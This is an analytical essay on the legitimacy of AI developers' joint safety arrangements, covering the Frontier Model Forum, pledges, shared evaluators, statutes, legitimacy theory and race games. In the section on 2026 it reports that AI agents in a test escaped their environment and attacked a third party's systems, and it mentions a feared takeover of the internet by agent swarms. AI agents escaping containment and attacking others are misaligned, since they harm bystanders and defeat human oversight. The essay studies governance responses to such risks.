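# Voluntary and compelled safety arrangements among AI developers: what makes them legitimate

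## The arrangements and the question of legitimacy

AI companies that compete with one another also make agreements about safety. They fund joint bodies, sign common pledges, let the same outside testers examine their models and warn each other of attacks. A *collective safety arrangement* is any joint body, code, pledge or evaluation scheme through which several AI developers limit or check their own conduct for safety. Most of the companies involved are *frontier developers*, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

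When rival developers agree on safety rules, it is fair to ask who gave them the right. Nobody elected them, they have products to sell, and their rules affect people who never agreed to them, such as smaller competitors and the public. A government order may sometimes be better, but it also needs a justification, because governments can act without clear authority, on poor information, or for reasons that have little to do with safety.

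### The range of arrangements

The table lists the arrangements from least to most compelled. The order is rough, since governments sometimes press companies hard to sign a "voluntary" pledge.

| Type | What a developer takes on | If it refuses | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private consortium | Fees and conditions of membership | It stays outside | Frontier Model Forum |
| Signed pledge | A public promise | Criticism, but no penalty | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) |
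| Shared evaluator | Access for an independent tester that several developers use | Its models go without that check | METR |
| State-funded testing | Access for a government's testers | Usually no legal penalty | UK AI Security Institute |
| Private regulator under public supervision | The rules of a private body that a public authority oversees | It may lose access to the market | FINRA, in US finance; for AI, proposals only |
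| Legal duty | Whatever the statute requires | Penalties | California's SB 53 |

Pledges cover more companies than the consortium does. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI were among the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, according to Besley's *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (2024). Several developers signed a newer pledge at the White House in September 2026. Companies usually spell out their promises in a published safety policy, which names the capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, that would call for extra precautions. METR counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of them do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

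METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation, is an example of a shared evaluator. Developers have come to rely on it so heavily that ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* listed "METR's monopoly on trust" among its topics. The UK AI Security Institute does comparable work within government, and the Cabinet Office announced its new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Many developers also have voluntary channels with the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

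FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. AI has no equivalent yet, though several people have proposed one.

Legal duties depend on where the legislator sets the threshold for training computation. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the European Union sets it at 10^25 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, while California and New York set it at 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore cross the European threshold but not the American ones.

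### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In their joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised technical evaluations and a public library of solutions to serve the whole industry. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum still had six members in June 2026, when its executive director listed them in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Elon Musk's xAI is the only major frontier laboratory outside the Forum. That count excludes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which the same article describes as closing in on the frontier.

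A company that wants to join must meet conditions of three kinds, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page set out in 2024:

- It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models, or to deploy them at scale.
- It must have a safety record. It has to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, support outside research, and show that its internal reviews can delay or suspend a release.
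- It must take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

For membership, the Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months, so a company can trail the leader by some months and still meet the capability condition. The Forum chose this wider definition to bring in more companies with something to contribute. The safety conditions leave a good deal to judgement, such as how much evidence of a review process is enough, and an applicant's competitors sit on the board that oversees the Forum.

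That board consists of representatives of the member companies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, and the members' fees fund the work. Under American tax law, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) business association, not a charity. It has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing information channels "rather than creating entirely new" ones, and asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. The members have an interest in this advice, though it may not be lobbying in the legal sense.

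Much of the Forum's work is not public. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which member companies share three kinds of information only with each other (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help develop chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

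All six members have signed. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and the Forum was planning to try the exchange with other frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says the exchange has helped companies make their models safer, but it doesn't say how many warnings they passed on or how many flaws they fixed as a result. Some of this reticence is reasonable, because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but outsiders have to take the Forum's word for how well the exchange works.

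The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. When a developer briefs an agency voluntarily, the two decide together what is useful to share. Under a reporting duty, the developer must disclose whatever the law requires, including things it would have preferred to keep to itself.

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had listed eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports on its *Publications* page. The first was a primer on red teaming (testing a system by attacking it), and later ones covered thresholds for dangerous capabilities, third-party assessment and the security of AI agents. The Forum has also allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.

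The Forum's latest step, in November 2026, was the first version of a framework for rating how serious a cyber jailbreak is. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the rating depends on what restricted capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the technique is to use and how easily others can find it. The Forum invited public comments until 21 December.

At the end of 2026 the Forum is a group of six large companies that pools warnings, pays for research and writes guidance. Its three mandates are to identify good practice, advance the science and help information flow. None of them lets it inspect a member, stop a release or impose a fine. This limits both the harm the Forum could do to outsiders by overreaching and what it could do about a reckless member.

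### Four terms

Arguments about these arrangements often go wrong because people use one word for several things. The example of a residents' association that wants to ban noise in a block of flats after 10 p.m. is enough to distinguish the main terms.

An arrangement is *legitimate* if it has the right to set rules that others have reason to respect. The association plausibly has that right if the leases provide for it and every household has a vote.

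*Acceptance* is the belief of members or the public that an arrangement is legitimate, whether or not the belief is justified. The residents may willingly obey a committee that rigged its election if they don't know about the rigging.

*Coercion* means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be. A chairman coerces a tenant if he threatens to cut off her water unless she signs the house rules, but not if he offers a spare parking space to anyone who signs.

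*Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. For example, a treasurer is accountable if he must defend the accounts at a meeting that can dismiss him, but not if he only posts a summary on a noticeboard.

In the debate about AI, people most often confuse the first two. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new testing body in July 2026, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day, according to TechCentral. Their endorsement is good evidence of acceptance among the companies the body would test, but it does very little to show whether the body would have a right to bind a start-up or a Chinese developer, or whether the public would have reason to trust its verdicts.

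### Why the question became pressing in 2026

An incident in July 2026 made it hard to treat the safety arrangements of AI developers as a private matter. Until then, the failures they guarded against had been largely hypothetical. During a test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) escaped their closed environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others and had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the industry took the episode as a wake-up call. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* refers to breaches by unreleased models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

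The same summer, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not agree on who should design those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who would prefer the laboratories to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who hoped the tools would not become excessive. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also signed, and he published his own pacing proposal in September.

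Meanwhile, federal rules made little headway in the United States. In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models. That week Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would require developers to hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI. It would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described it as the most serious AI safety bill so far but unlikely to pass, because House Democrats did not want to hand Republicans a success before the midterms and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical.

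In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn the reporting rules of California and New York into federal law. It would permanently displace the states' powers and leave enforcement to a single official at the Commerce Department. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi objected that nobody else could enforce the law if that official chose not to.

CAISI, which would have overseen the auditors under the June draft, was not well equipped to do so. Its director resigned in July after three months, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that he left no permanent successor. ChinaTalk put the agency's funding at $10 million, compared with the $100 million a year in the June draft. In September, Trump dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax", Business Today reported. By November the White House had a Super Intelligence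 Force, led by former US attorney Jay Clayton, to plan for threats from advanced AI, though a commentator in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* described Washington as having been disengaged until very recently.

The government did have power over developers. TechCentral cites the shutdown in June of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as proof that Washington could switch off the most powerful systems overnight. But there was no settled procedure, so developers could face drastic compulsion with few rules about when to expect it.

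The companies began to plan their own standards body. In July, Hassabis proposed that Washington would back the new body, the laboratories would pay for it, and tests that began as voluntary could later become a condition of selling in the American market. On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). But by the end of the month, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three were preparing to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026) by the end of the year or early in 2027.

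Both versions have drawn suspicion. Critics of the July plan feared that it would leave Washington in control, and Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, makes a related case for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. A body without the government avoids that danger but needs some other source of authority over anyone except its founders. Amodei's answer, in a June essay, was a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models.

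## Criteria for judging a collective safety arrangement

Political scientists and philosophers have long asked what gives an institution the right to make rules when the people affected cannot simply vote it out. Examples include the European Union, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the board that writes international accounting standards. Most theories that bear on AI safety bodies come from arguments about such institutions.

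### Participation, results and process

The best-known distinction comes from Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999). Rules gain *input legitimacy* when the people who live under them have a say in making them, and *output legitimacy* when the rules solve problems these people share. Scharpf thinks a democracy needs both, but for the European Union he looked mainly to output, because Europeans did not yet think of themselves as a single people.

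An AI safety body is in a similar position, because a dangerous model could harm people in almost any country, and those people do not form an electorate. Its defenders will therefore appeal to its results, arguing that it catches flaws that would otherwise reach the public. This is a respectable argument, but it makes the body's legitimacy depend on a factual claim that somebody has to check.

Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a category for what happens between participation and results. She called it *throughput legitimacy* and judged it by how efficient, accountable and transparent the process is, and how open it is to organised groups of citizens. Suppose two testing bodies reach the same correct verdict on a model, but one published its method and heard objections, while the other settled the wording in a private call with the developer.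 The public has much less reason to trust the second body's next report. Schmidt also argues that a change in participation, process or results affects the other two, for better or worse.

### Why people accept a regulator

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) sorts people's reasons for accepting an organisation into three kinds. Acceptance is *pragmatic* when the organisation serves their interests, *moral* when they approve of what it does, and *cognitive* when they take it for granted. A developer might accept a testing body because its certificate helps win customers. One of the developer's engineers might accept it because she thinks testing is right, and a customer because he has never imagined buying a model without a certificate.

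The legal scholar Julia Black reports in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008) that pragmatic acceptance is the least resilient kind and cognitive acceptance the most. If companies join a safety body mainly for commercial advantage, their support will probably weaken when the advantage goes.

Black mainly discusses *polycentric* regimes, in which several organisations share the work of regulating and no single one is in charge. The state is only one of them or plays no part. When one organisation writes a rule and another enforces it, it is hard to blame the first for poor enforcement or the second for the rule itself. AI safety already looks like this. The Frontier Model Forum writes guidance, METR evaluates models, each developer decides when to release, and a public agency may have some legal power, so each can blame another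 if a dangerous model is released.

Regulators without legal powers often rely on the reputations of other organizations, which may demand concessions in return. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to help enforce its standards. Black notes that it had to give up its blacklists of countries to get their help, because neither institution found the blacklists acceptable. A well-regarded evaluator could likewise set conditions for endorsing a consortium, such as the right to publish its findings.

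Black is explaining how regulators win and lose acceptance. She deliberately offers no test of when they deserve it.

### A standard for institutions without a world government

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) argues that an institution is legitimate if it is morally justified in making rules and seeking compliance, and if the people under those rules have reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, that don't depend on liking each rule. A club member has such a reason if she agreed to follow the club's rules, even when she thinks one of them is silly. The difficult case for an AI developer is when testers advise it to delay a launch and it thinks they are wrong, because it needs no outside authority to make it fix a flaw it already wants to fix.

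Buchanan and Keohane set the bar lower than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and if they refused to support any institution that fell short of it, they would lose the institutions through which they could make progress. They propose three criteria:

- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as the right to physical security. An AI safety body would fail if it repeatedly concealed life-threatening flaws to protect its members' launches.
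- *Comparative benefit.* The institution must provide something that people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better without excessive costs of transition. A consortium therefore has to be better than any public regulator that a country could realistically set up, and not merely better than nothing.
- *Integrity.* There must be no glaring gap between what the institution professes and what it does. In the 1990s the IMF relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. An AI body would have the same fault if it promised equal tests for everyone and waived them for its largest member.

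An institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of these criteria and meets them more fully. Buchanan and Keohane accept that people might reasonably support an institution that fails one of them if the alternatives are bad enough and the institution is able and willing to improve.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the criteria, because insiders hold most of the information. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to someone buying a used car, who may reasonably assume the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic look at it. Likewise, outsiders may presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds what they need to judge it. The presumption in favour of openness is strong but not absolute, so the Forum could justify withholding its jailbreaks more easily than withholding the number its members have fixed.

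Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies that states create, such as the WTO. Keohane later adapted their standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public, which suggests that it can apply in other settings. For AI, the standard needs one adjustment, which is to give a company's consent less weight than a democratic state's. Buchanan and Keohane give considerable weight to the continuing consent of democratic states because those states represent their citizens. A company represents its shareholders at most, so its consent is much weaker evidence of what the public would agree to.

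### Whether the members' consent is enough

A simpler standard is the *consent view*, which holds that an arrangement is legitimate if its members freely agreed to it and it violates nobody's rights. On this view, six developers that warn each other about jailbreaks need no more permission from the public than six hospitals that warn each other about a faulty drug. Members must follow the rules because they promised to, and a company that dislikes the rules can stay out.

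Requiring each party's consent is attractive when some parties have much more at stake than others. If every party had an equal vote, a majority with little at stake could bind a minority with a great deal at stake. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses this problem in connection with the philosopher Thomas Christiano's work on international law. When states make law by agreement, a state can protect itself by declining to join. A small developer likewise has reason to prefer a contract it can refuse over being bound by a majority vote.

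The main objection is that the risks fall on people who never agreed to them. If several developers decide together that a model's ability to help with cyberattacks is an acceptable risk, the hospitals and power companies that attackers would target have not consented. A developer can promise to restrain itself, but it has no authority to accept danger on a hospital's behalf. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar argument about states. A government that systematically abuses its own citizens cannot make an international body legitimate by consenting to it, because the government has no legitimacy to pass on. They also doubt that members always consent freely. A weak country can hardly refuse to join the WTO when staying out would do it so much harm, and a start-up could face the same choice if customers bought only from members of a safety body.

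A consent theorist can reply that damaging someone's interests is different from violating her rights. A baker who opens a shop across the street from another bakery may ruin it without wronging anyone, and if everybody affected had a veto, hardly any two companies could agree on anything. Besides, the danger comes from building and releasing the models, which the companies would do anyway. If the agreement makes them more careful, outsiders are safer than they would have been and have no complaint against it. They may well have a complaint against a reckless developer, but they should sue that developer or ask for a law against what it does rather than demand a vote in the consortium.

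This reply seems right about arrangements that only add precautions to what each member would have done alone, such as the Forum's exchange of warnings. It is much weaker when an arrangement changes how outsiders behave. A hospital may rely on a seal of approval instead of testing a model itself, and a legislature may put off a law because developers have promised to regulate themselves. Outsiders could then be worse off, even though every member joined freely and kept its word.

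The consent theorist also has to say when a risk violates somebody's rights. If every risk did, nobody could drive a car. But if a risk violated rights only once it caused harm, Hugging Face would have had no grounds to complain about OpenAI's July 2026 test until the agents attacked its systems. Any line between these extremes is a judgement about how much danger strangers have to accept, and developers cannot settle that by agreeing among themselves.

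### Eight questions

The theories and the dispute about consent suggest eight questions to ask about any collective safety arrangement, whether companies founded it or a government ordered it.

1. Could each member refuse? A promise gives a rule authority only if the company had a real choice. Philosophers disagree about where coercion begins, but a company that would lose its main market by refusing clearly has less choice than one that would lose an invitation to meetings.

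2. Can it leave? A company that agreed to the rules of 2023 has not thereby agreed to those of 2026. Exit can also be too easy, since a member might walk out the day before an embarrassing test result.

3. Who decides? *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as "failing" on legitimacy. The main reasons are that no democratic body authorised them and that the companies define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. The paper adds that Anthropic revised its safety policy without consulting affected parties, safety researchers or governments.

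4. Are outsiders shut out? This applies to competitors that want to join or sell their products, and also to members of the public who want a hearing. An arrangement can treat one group well and the other badly.

5. Who pays? Industry funding doesn't by itself discredit a body, because the money has to come from somewhere. It matters more whether those who pay can cut the budget after an unwelcome verdict. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors, which does little for the people whose lives its projects affect.

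6. Who may inspect? *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four scenarios for governing AI models while they are in use, and industry self-regulation comes out weakest. Three of the mechanisms it examines cannot work there at all, because they need a trusted third party to certify what the companies claim. However, the paper defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier, and it accepts that a consortium with accredited laboratories or outside auditors could do better. Its finding therefore counts against companies that check themselves and leaves open how well other private arrangements might work.

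7. What follows a breach? The answer may be nothing, bad publicity, the loss of a certificate or a fine. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a middle course. Developers could opt in to certification by a private body and receive protection from certain lawsuits in return, and the body could revoke that protection if they broke its standards.

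8. Does risk fall? The right comparison is with what would have happened without the arrangement. A count of meetings or reports says little about this, and so does a quiet year, which may have been luck.

The more power an arrangement has, the better its answers need to be. A group that exchanges warnings can manage with a closed membership and modest outside scrutiny. A body that can keep a competitor's model off the market needs good answers to nearly all eight questions.

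### When the criteria conflict

An arrangement can do well on some criteria because it does badly on others. Imagine two bodies that test the same models. The Panel has twelve specialists. It meets in private, publishes nothing, finishes each test in three weeks and gets developers to fix nine in ten serious flaws before release. The Assembly has sixty seats for developers, trade unions, consumer groups and governments. It publishes everything but takes nine months per test. Most developers have released their models by then, so only two in ten serious flaws are fixed before release.

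In Scharpf's terms, the Panel has far more output legitimacy and the Assembly far more input legitimacy. Black calls this sort of conflict a legitimacy dilemma, because a regulator has to disappoint one group to satisfy another. Companies subject to a standard often want experts or their own representatives to write it, while campaigners and governments want the body that writes it to have a wider membership.

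An organization can lose legitimacy by trying to satisfy each of its critics in turn. ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, repeatedly changed its membership and procedures in response to different critics and, by one account that Black cites, ended up with little legitimacy with anyone. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, balances votes among social, environmental and economic chambers. This gives its members an orderly way to handle their disagreements but doesn't end them.

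If the flaws could kill people, the difference between nine and two matters a great deal, and the Panel has the better claim for the time being. But the Panel excludes the public in order to get better results, so nobody outside can confirm the figure of nine, and the public has no reason to believe it. The Panel could fix much of this without slowing down much by letting an independent auditor examine a sample of its confidential reports and publish a judgement on whether they support that figure.

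It would also help if a legislature, or something like the Assembly, set the acceptable level of risk in advance and left the testing to the Panel. Specialists can measure how often a model assists with a cyberattack, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how often is too often. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin, whose work Black discusses, similarly considers ICANN a legitimate body for technical coordination but not for broader policy, because its decision-making is closed and few people can take part.

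Even so, some of the conflict would remain, because a model may show a danger that nobody foresaw when setting the limit, and somebody will have to decide within days how to respond. Whether people accept a few more missed flaws so that the public can have a say will depend on whether they care more about that right or about safety. The theories help describe this choice, but they don't determine how many more missed flaws to accept in exchange for a public hearing.

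### Why a mandate does not pass automatically

A *mandate*, a duty that the law imposes and backs with penalties, can still face these difficulties even though elected representatives passed it. Its advantages are that legislators have to face voters, including those whom no consortium would have invited, and that a court can fine a company that fails to comply.

Developers cannot refuse or leave a mandate, except perhaps by leaving the market, so its justification has to rest on the public's authority rather than on their consent. That authority weakens as officials make decisions further removed from any vote. Buchanan and Keohane point out that officials in a modern state do much that no voter or legislator decided, and that the public's general approval of the government hardly authorizes all of it. The FRONTIER Act would be an extreme case because a single official would enforce it.

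Such officials are also difficult to oversee. *Calling Regulators to Account* concludes that the political accountability of regulatory agencies "will always be complex and contested". Some countries have given consumer panels a legal mandate to represent the public before regulators, but the panels vary in capacity and struggle to stay independent while working closely with the regulator. Black's later *Constitutionalising regulatory governance systems* likewise describes regulation under a constitution as involving a continual search for trust and legitimacy in the public's eyes.

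Mandates also affect people outside the country that imposes them. Buchanan and Keohane note that democratic governments tend to disregard the interests of foreigners, who cannot vote them out. If an American law allowed the release of a model that made cyberattacks easier, a hospital in Nairobi would bear part of the risk but have no say in the law, just as it would have no say in an agreement among six companies.

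An institution can also compel developers without following the procedures that make a law worth respecting. The shutdown of Fable 5 suggests that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* was too quick to conclude, in April, that no institution could compel a frontier developer to withdraw a model. But an institution's power to shut down a model does not give it the right to do so, especially without a settled procedure.

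A statute can be valid and still achieve little. A legislature may create an inspection agency without funding enough staff, or set a training computation threshold too high to cover a dangerous smaller model.

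## Why developers join, and when agreement fails without compulsion

Developers do not need a law to make them do what is already in their interest. How much compulsion a safety arrangement needs therefore depends on what its members would do voluntarily, which depends largely on what each expects the others to do.

### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B are each building a more capable model. Each can be careful and hold its model back until it finishes its safety tests, or it can race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the two companies, with A's value first.

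| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same goes for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

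A fine can remove the incentive to race. Suppose an inspector catches a racing company with probability *p* and fines it *F*, so the expected fine is *p* × *F*. Without the fine, racing is worth 1 more than care, whatever the other company does, so care becomes the better choice once *p* × *F* exceeds 1. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine must be more than 2, and with a 10% chance, more than 10.

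Suppose the lone racer's gain falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because customers avoid a model that skipped its tests. If B is careful, A now gets 3 by being careful and only 2 by racing, so mutual care holds without any penalty. But if A expects B to race, A would still rather race and get 1 than be careful and get 0. Care is therefore the better bet only if A thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will be careful too. An inspector who shows each company what the other is doing can provide that confidence without fining anyone.

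The first case needs enforcement. Inspection alone would not be enough, because a company that knows its rival is being careful still earns more by racing. Inspection is what the second case needs.

Real companies face this choice repeatedly, so A could threaten to race in every later round if B races once. With the original numbers, that threat is enough to deter B if B values each round at least a third as much as the one before it. The threat fails if the first company to race gets so far ahead that its rival can no longer retaliate. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains how this could happen. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, the same pause might put the company several months behind, and the gap would keep growing.

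*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a fuller model of a two-player race, from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The players' choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Both may pause, or both may race. In a case called Trust, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't, as in the second game above. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the other races to catch up. A larger prize for the winner reduces the room for agreement more than any other factor.

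Developers probably face different incentives for different precautions. A developer gives up little by warning a competitor about a jailbreak, so developers can manage such warnings among themselves. Holding back a flagship model for months looks much harder to sustain without compulsion.

### An agreement can suit both companies and still be too weak

So far the game includes only A and B. Suppose they can agree on either a light standard, with one month of tests, or a strict one, with six. The light standard gives them 3 each, as before, and the strict one 2 each. The public suffers harm, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, that doesn't lower either company's payoff.

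| What both companies do | Value to the companies together | Harm to the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Follow the light standard | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Follow the strict standard | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Everyone prefers the light standard to a race. The strict standard would be better still overall, but the companies have no commercial reason to choose it, because it would cost them 2 between them and the reduction of 5 in harm would benefit other people. Better inspection would not change this. Even if the companies complied perfectly with the light standard, the public would still suffer a harm of 6.

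The light agreement therefore looks good compared with no agreement, but much worse compared with the best alternative that a country could realistically set up, which is the comparison Buchanan and Keohane ask for. To close the gap, a government could set the strict standard itself, or a court could make the companies pay for the harm.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a commitment to pause that didn't depend on what its competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of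 more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) released a third version of the policy without that pledge. In it, Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind while its competitors carried on. The new policy separates the precautions that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs from those it plans to take itself.

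This reasoning is sound in the first game. A company that promises to be careful whatever its rival does may get 0 while the rival gets 4, and the public still faces a reckless developer. But the reasoning is not an objection to a promise to pause if competitors pause too. In the second game, that promise would be enough once the companies could check on each other.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He credited the company with admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking the promise later. The pledge had also been less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

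OpenAI's 2025 safety framework has a comparable escape clause. As Rodriguez points out, it allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. If every developer reserves this right, one reckless company can lead all the others to loosen their standards, and each can truthfully say it was only responding to a competitor.

Anthropic has nonetheless held back since then. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows its developers' intentions. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no security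 incident had forced the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Competition evidently leaves a company some room to restrain itself, but perhaps not much. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make the next one more capable. Amodei proposes legislation that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The difference may be partly because the 14-day wait is only an experiment. But the game also gives reason to expect a company to offer less on its own than it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

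### Free riding and mutual coercion

The problem gets harder with more companies. Suppose a shared library of safety tests would cost 5 to build and be worth 2 to each of six developers. Together they would gain 12, but none will spend 5 to get 2, and each hopes somebody else will pay. The economist Mancur Olson analysed this *free riding* in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that small groups have an advantage because one member may gain enough to bear the whole cost. If the library were worth 6 to the largest developer, that developer would build it alone and the other five could use it for free. Even so, Olson expected small groups to provide too little, because the largest member has no reason to spend more than its own gains justify.

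Groups can also use *selective incentives*, which reward only those who contribute or penalise only those who don't. Olson's examples include the American Medical Association, which offered its members a medical journal and help with malpractice suits. The Frontier Model Forum's members-only warnings similarly reward developers for joining, but they don't give developers a reason to delay a launch.

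A reward for careful conduct itself is harder to arrange. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the job market provides one. He writes that many recruits have chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates mention the practice because they want the job. The effect may well be real, but the evidence for it is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, and the effect can only reward practices that recruits know about.

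The ecologist Garrett Hardin had little faith in voluntary restraint. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) he imagined herdsmen who share a pasture. Each keeps the whole profit from an extra cow but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so they all keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. He argued that appeals to conscience make matters worse, because the herdsmen who listen lose out to those who don't. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He counted any enforced rule as coercion, including a tax that people vote for although each would rather not pay it, so coercion in his sense need not involve an unjust threat.

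Hardin's wording also matters for legitimacy. If the largest developers agree on a rule and ask a government to impose it on everyone, the coercion is mutual among those developers, but not for start-ups or the public unless a legislature has given them a say.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's proposal of September 2026 begins with a promise by one company and ends with something close to Hardin's remedy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, and he thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly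 reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

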